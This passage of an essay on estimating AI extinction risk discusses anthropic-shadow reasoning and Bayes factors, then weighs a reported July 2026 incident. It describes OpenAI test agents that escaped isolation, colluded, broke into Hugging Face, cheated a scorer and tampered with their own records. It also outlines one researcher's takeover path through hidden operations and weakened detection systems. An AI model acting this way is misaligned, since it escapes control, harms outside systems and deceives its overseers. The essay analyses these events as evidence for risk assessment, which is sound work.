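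His other reason is that humans could never look back and find that humanity had gone extinct. He argues that our survival so far was therefore inevitable and shouldn't lower our estimate of the risk. He calls the opposite view the "anthropic shadow fallacy". The term comes from *Anthropic shadow* (2010), in which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used "shadow" for the part of history that observers can't see because events there would have left no observers. They argued that people who ignore it will underestimate the risk of such events.

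Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow creates no such bias. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had different evidence. Thomas accepts that, given our survival, the true rate of potentially deadly events is probably higher than the recorded rate. But our survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

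A forum discussion of the paper, started by Rose (2024) under the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, includes a worked example by a commenter called Trammell. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first. On one, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of ending the world at the end of each year, and on the other the chance is 10 percent. The people alive in the second year know that the first hypothesis gave them a 50 percent chance of getting there and the second gave them 90 percent. In the simplest case, where the world can last only two years, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 50 percent to

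*0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) = 36%*

They should draw the same conclusion as if they had been watching for rain and the first year had been dry. It doesn't matter that they would have survived to see rain but not extinction.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, so Trammell tried the two best-known approaches. One treats you as a random observer within whichever world is real, and the other gives extra weight to worlds with more observers. Both gave 36 percent, but when the world could last a third year, they gave 40 and 36 percent. Lukas Finnveden found a similar small gap with two planets. Trammell traced these gaps to a separate dispute over whether to expect a world with few observers in the first place, and Finnveden found this explanation persuasive.

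Robins's argument requires keeping the dangerous hypothesis at 50 percent, which means first choosing a moment in time and then considering only worlds where somebody is alive at that moment. Trammell knew of nobody who defends that approach. Finnveden thought counting an unusually narrow set of observers might produce it, but called that choice "kind of wild".

If Thomas is right, humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries is straightforward evidence about any hazard present throughout. That slightly strengthens the survival prior, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had corrected for a supposed bias in this evidence. Their main correction was small, so the 0.1 percent hardly changes.

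It doesn't justify Robins's factor of 0.75, however, because Shapira raised a better objection in the debate. He asked Robins to compare a world where humanity dies out in 2027 with one where it lasts much longer. Until 2027, people in both worlds would see the same thing, a species that has never gone extinct. Someone sentenced to hang tomorrow can't take comfort in having woken up every morning so far. Our survival is evidence about dangers that were already there, but it is equally likely whether or not AI will kill everyone when it arrives, so its Bayes factor on that question is 1. Robins conceded at the time that he had been wrong to call the adjustment a Bayes factor, but he kept the adjustment, at 0.8.

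Unlike survival, failed predictions are evidence about how often warnings turn out to be false, so a modest discount for them is still reasonable if the earlier warnings resemble the one about AI. Applying the 0.75 factor again, this time to the odds, would lower Robins's own estimate from 42.2 to 35.4 percent and his average with the superforecasters from 17.4 to 14.7 percent.

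## What the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in is worth as evidence

Most of the forecasts so far were made before July 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but an optimist who asks for extraordinary evidence should still be able to say how much weight an event like this deserves, and so should anyone who thinks it proves the optimist wrong.

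### The break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. The agents left messages in a shared service for installing software, used the same service to reach the internet, and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

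Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Fortune (2026) had earlier described the agents as looking for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the hidden codes by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Most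 joined anyway, because they expected it to help with the cheating and tended to help one another. They also tampered with records of their own actions, though Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

### Two theories that fit the same history

Five months earlier, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a forum post, had argued that no event of this kind can settle the dispute about extinction. Astronomers can start with very different guesses about the risk of an asteroid impact, but they agree on how asteroids move, so each new observation brings their estimates closer together. With AI, people disagree about the theories themselves. One theory might predict that AI will eventually kill everyone and another that institutions will keep it safe, while both fit everything that has happened so far.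 The Bayes factor between them is then close to 1, so the evidence barely changes the odds. The author thinks even a thousand years of safe AI would not change this.

The post argues that averaging over many theories doesn't solve the problem, because people also disagree about which theories are simple. It treats each worldview as a programming language and gives a theory a higher prior if it takes less code to write, with each extra bit halving the prior. Suppose one group of theories puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If the first group is ten bits shorter in one language and ten bits longer in the other, two perfect reasoners with the same evidence, each using one of the languages, would put the total risk at 49.95 and 0.15 percent. According to the post, such gaps are still limited by how much code it takes to translate one language into the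 other.

According to the post, defining existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential also creates a problem. Nobody can confirm in a finite time that a loss is permanent, since people might recover later. Two forecasters who write down precise definitions will therefore classify some futures differently. This is a fair warning about broad forecasts of "doom", but it matters much less for extinction, because checking whether anybody is alive doesn't require watching forever.

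A commenter replied with the example of a planet that has never been hit by a meteor. If its inhabitants saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could use physics to predict what would happen. The author agreed, because everyone accepts the mechanism in that case. The commenter also repeated Xu's claim that strong evidence is common, and suggested that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations as they built superintelligence. The author answered that unlimited computing power can't replace missing facts about which theory is true. That seems right, and no real forecaster can run the simulation anyway.

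The commenter was more persuasive about how people argue. Those who expect doom and those who don't both rely on models of how algorithms, economies and governments work, and each side challenges the other's models with facts about the world. A specific argument for catastrophe consists of steps, such as developers failing to keep their systems inside a test, and evidence can make a step more or less likely long before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen.

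Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an incident like the break-in has a probability of 0.9 if AI is hard to control and 0.5 if it is not. The Bayes factor for "hard to control" is

*0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8*

and someone who thought the two equally likely should now put the probability that AI is hard to control at 64 percent.

The author conceded in the comments that rival frameworks predict some facts better than others, but thought that each side could adjust its theory until both fitted the record perfectly. People who think AI is easy to control can describe a version of their theory in which such break-ins happen. In the illustration, however, that version held only half of their theory's probability before the break-in, while the matching version of the opposing theory held nine tenths. The Bayes factor between these two surviving versions is 1, as the author says. The overall factor of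 1.8 comes from the versions that the break-in ruled out, and it would be 1 only if the break-in had been equally probable under both theories.

### From control to extinction

The factor of 1.8 applies to "hard to control", not to extinction. Its effect on the probability of extinction depends on how a forecaster divides the risk between the chance that AI is hard to control and the chance that it causes extinction if it is. The table shows three ways of arriving at the 0.1 percent prior and one way of arriving at 10 percent, assuming that AI causes extinction only if it is hard to control.

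| Chance that AI is hard to control | Risk of extinction if it is | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 12.9% |

On these numbers, the break-in raises a prior of 0.1 percent to at most 0.18 percent. Raising it to 10 percent would take a Bayes factor of 111, so an optimist can accept that the event is evidence of danger and still expect humanity to survive. The break-in doesn't change the more worried forecaster's estimate very much either.

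The result depends on the invented false-alarm rate of 0.5, the chance that a safe world would produce such an incident. If that chance were 1 in 20, the factor would be 18, and the total in the first row would rise to 1.7 percent. The test conditions suggest a high false-alarm rate. OpenAI had removed protections and set tasks that may have been impossible, and it later found that its ordinary product settings can make models over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure during this test. An incident under such conditions would be unsurprising even if AI were fairly easy to control. It is harder to explain in this way why hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate cooperated, and why some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

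Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she got wrong before investigating, including the number of agents and how far they would go to help each other. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test or looking up answers. Compared with those cases, she writes, the break-in feels "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over. The figure describes how far the behaviour has come, not how likely it is to go the rest of the way.

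Her surprise doesn't measure the strength of the evidence either. She might have given the event a probability of 0.02 if AI is hard to control and 0.01 if it is easy. It would then have astonished her in both cases, but the Bayes factor would be only 2. A commenter who was not surprised might have given it 0.9 and 0.45, and should update their odds by the same factor.

### Which step the evidence reaches

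Cotra describes how agents might get from a break-in to a takeover. They would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company gave agents more of its work, they could gain control of the company and of future models, while governments and armies depended on those models. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the hidden operation within six months. The break-in is good evidence about that first stage, because the agents coordinated without permission and tampered with records. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could keep such an operation going for years, or turn control of a company into control of an army.

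Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look useful, is the closest of his six to "hard to control". In a rough calculation, multiplying the odds of that premise alone by the illustrative 1.8 raises its probability from 40 to 55 percent, and his original total from 5.1 to 7.0 percent. The same change raises the superforecasters' probability for the premise from 58 to 71 percent, but the product of their six medians only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent. Even if they became certain of the premise, the product would reach only 0.36 percent, because they gave just a 5 percent chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

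Only evidence about recovery would change their minds much, and the break-in provides mixed evidence on that. People did stop it, and most of the harm was to computer systems that their owners could repair or rebuild. But OpenAI's technical report describes missed chances. An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. OpenAI believes that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An optimist can see this as a mistake that is easy to fix, while a pessimist can point out that the company had the right tool and hadn't used it here.

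### Why incidents don't multiply

If each incident had a factor of 1.8 for extinction itself, eight independent incidents would have a combined factor of 110 and raise the survival prior to almost 10 percent. The earlier episodes in OpenAI's report would count towards the eight only if they were independent. Agents were leaving each other notes by 12 May, had reached the internet by 26 May, gained administrator access to the shared software service on 26 June, and overloaded it so badly that it failed on 4 July.

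These episodes are far from independent. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, and that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the earlier one existed. Once a forecaster knows about the first episode, the second is likely whether or not AI in general is hard to control. If its probability is then 0.95 if AI is hard to control and 0.9 if it isn't, the second episode adds a factor of 1.06, and the two together have a factor of 1.9. Treating them as independent, with a factor of 1.8 each, would give 3.24.

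Counting each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate piece of evidence would be worse. It would give a Bayes factor 179 digits long, even though many of them joined because other agents had told them what to do.

How far the evidence extends beyond OpenAI depends on what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether misbehaviour like this comes from particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned remedies would remove the cause. If one badly designed run was responsible, the whole series is roughly one piece of evidence, mostly about that run. Similar behaviour in a model another company trained by different methods would add much more evidence.

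### Proof of danger or useful warning

The February post also argues that a single event can push two people further apart. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security flaws. Someone who already worries about control takes this as proof that AI is advancing faster than people can contain it. Someone else expects the shock to bring regulation and better safety work before more dangerous systems arrive, and becomes less worried. The post concludes that more evidence need not bring people into agreement and may divide them permanently.

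The break-in fits this description well. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot", which can mean that the danger is real, that people now have time to act, or both. In the last row of the table, the probability that AI is hard to control rises from 50 to 64 percent. Suppose the break-in also makes companies more careful, so that the risk of extinction if AI is hard to control falls from 20 to 15 percent. The total risk then drops slightly, from 10 to 9.6 percent. If companies hardly change and the risk of extinction if AI is hard to control falls only to 18 percent, the total rises to 11.6 percent.

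Two forecasters can therefore agree on the factor of 1.8 and still revise their estimates in opposite directions, because they expect different responses to the break-in. This disagreement is easier to investigate than a difference in worldview. OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires monitoring for tests of its most capable models, and outsiders can watch whether such measures last and work.

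Consistency also limits how reassuring a warning can be. A forecaster's estimate before the incident has to equal the average of what it would become with and without the incident, weighted by the probability of each. On the numbers above, someone who goes from 10 to 9.6 percent after the break-in would have had to go up to 10.8 percent if no such incident had happened. Someone who would have lowered their estimate in either case is being inconsistent.

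The author's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on an observable warning sign and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. One example in the post is an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had already stated Bayes factors for several such signs, and some participants still disagreed about the direction. Agreeing in advance prevents people from choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards, but evidence can count without such agreement.

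Platformer's July 2026 column *A big week for AI denialism* describes people who dismissed the break-in as a marketing stunt or said that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. The event would be worth little as evidence if OpenAI had staged it, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Outside investigators later analysed more than a thousand records of what the agents did, though they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The objection about intentions does not change the Bayes factor, which depends only on how often systems behave like this in each kind of world.

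### Too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that one can give a probability to a unique event, but object to governments using such estimates to make policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic only through past cases, a trusted theory or a record of good judgement. Insurers have past cases of car accidents, and astronomers have both past cases and a theory for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor find no sufficiently close past case and no reliable theory for extinction by AI, so they consider the estimates guesses. They also think that hardly any evidence could change such a guess, so people keep the prior they started with.

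They argue that a forecaster's record doesn't help, because nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

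The figures are so large because few of the forecasts concern rare events. Among 10,000 events whose true probabilities are all below 1 percent and average 0.5 percent, about 50 should happen. The second forecaster would predict 100, and chance would rarely produce a gap that big. Researchers could detect the habit by testing people on rare events alone. That would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection, that skill with rare events of a familiar kind may not carry over to AI.

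They are right that no calculation based on the break-in can produce a trustworthy probability of extinction, because the 0.9 and 0.5 were invented and any real figures would rest on judgement. But their claim that evidence can hardly change these estimates is too strong, for the same reason as the February post's: evidence can change a forecaster's view of whether developers can contain their systems, and therefore their estimate of extinction risk, though perhaps only from 0.1 to 0.18 percent.

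Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid restricting AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this in a footnote that places the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable way to decide who has to make the case, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

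How much the unreliability matters depends on the policy. Suppose a restriction would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government would accept it if this lowered the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points. The restriction is then worth adopting if the risk is at least 0.5 percent. A government that thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent has to judge whether it is above or below 0.5 percent, even if it ends up leaving AI unrestricted. Stricter isolation for hacking tests is a much easier decision, because preventing ordinary break-ins could justify it even if the risk of extinction were zero.
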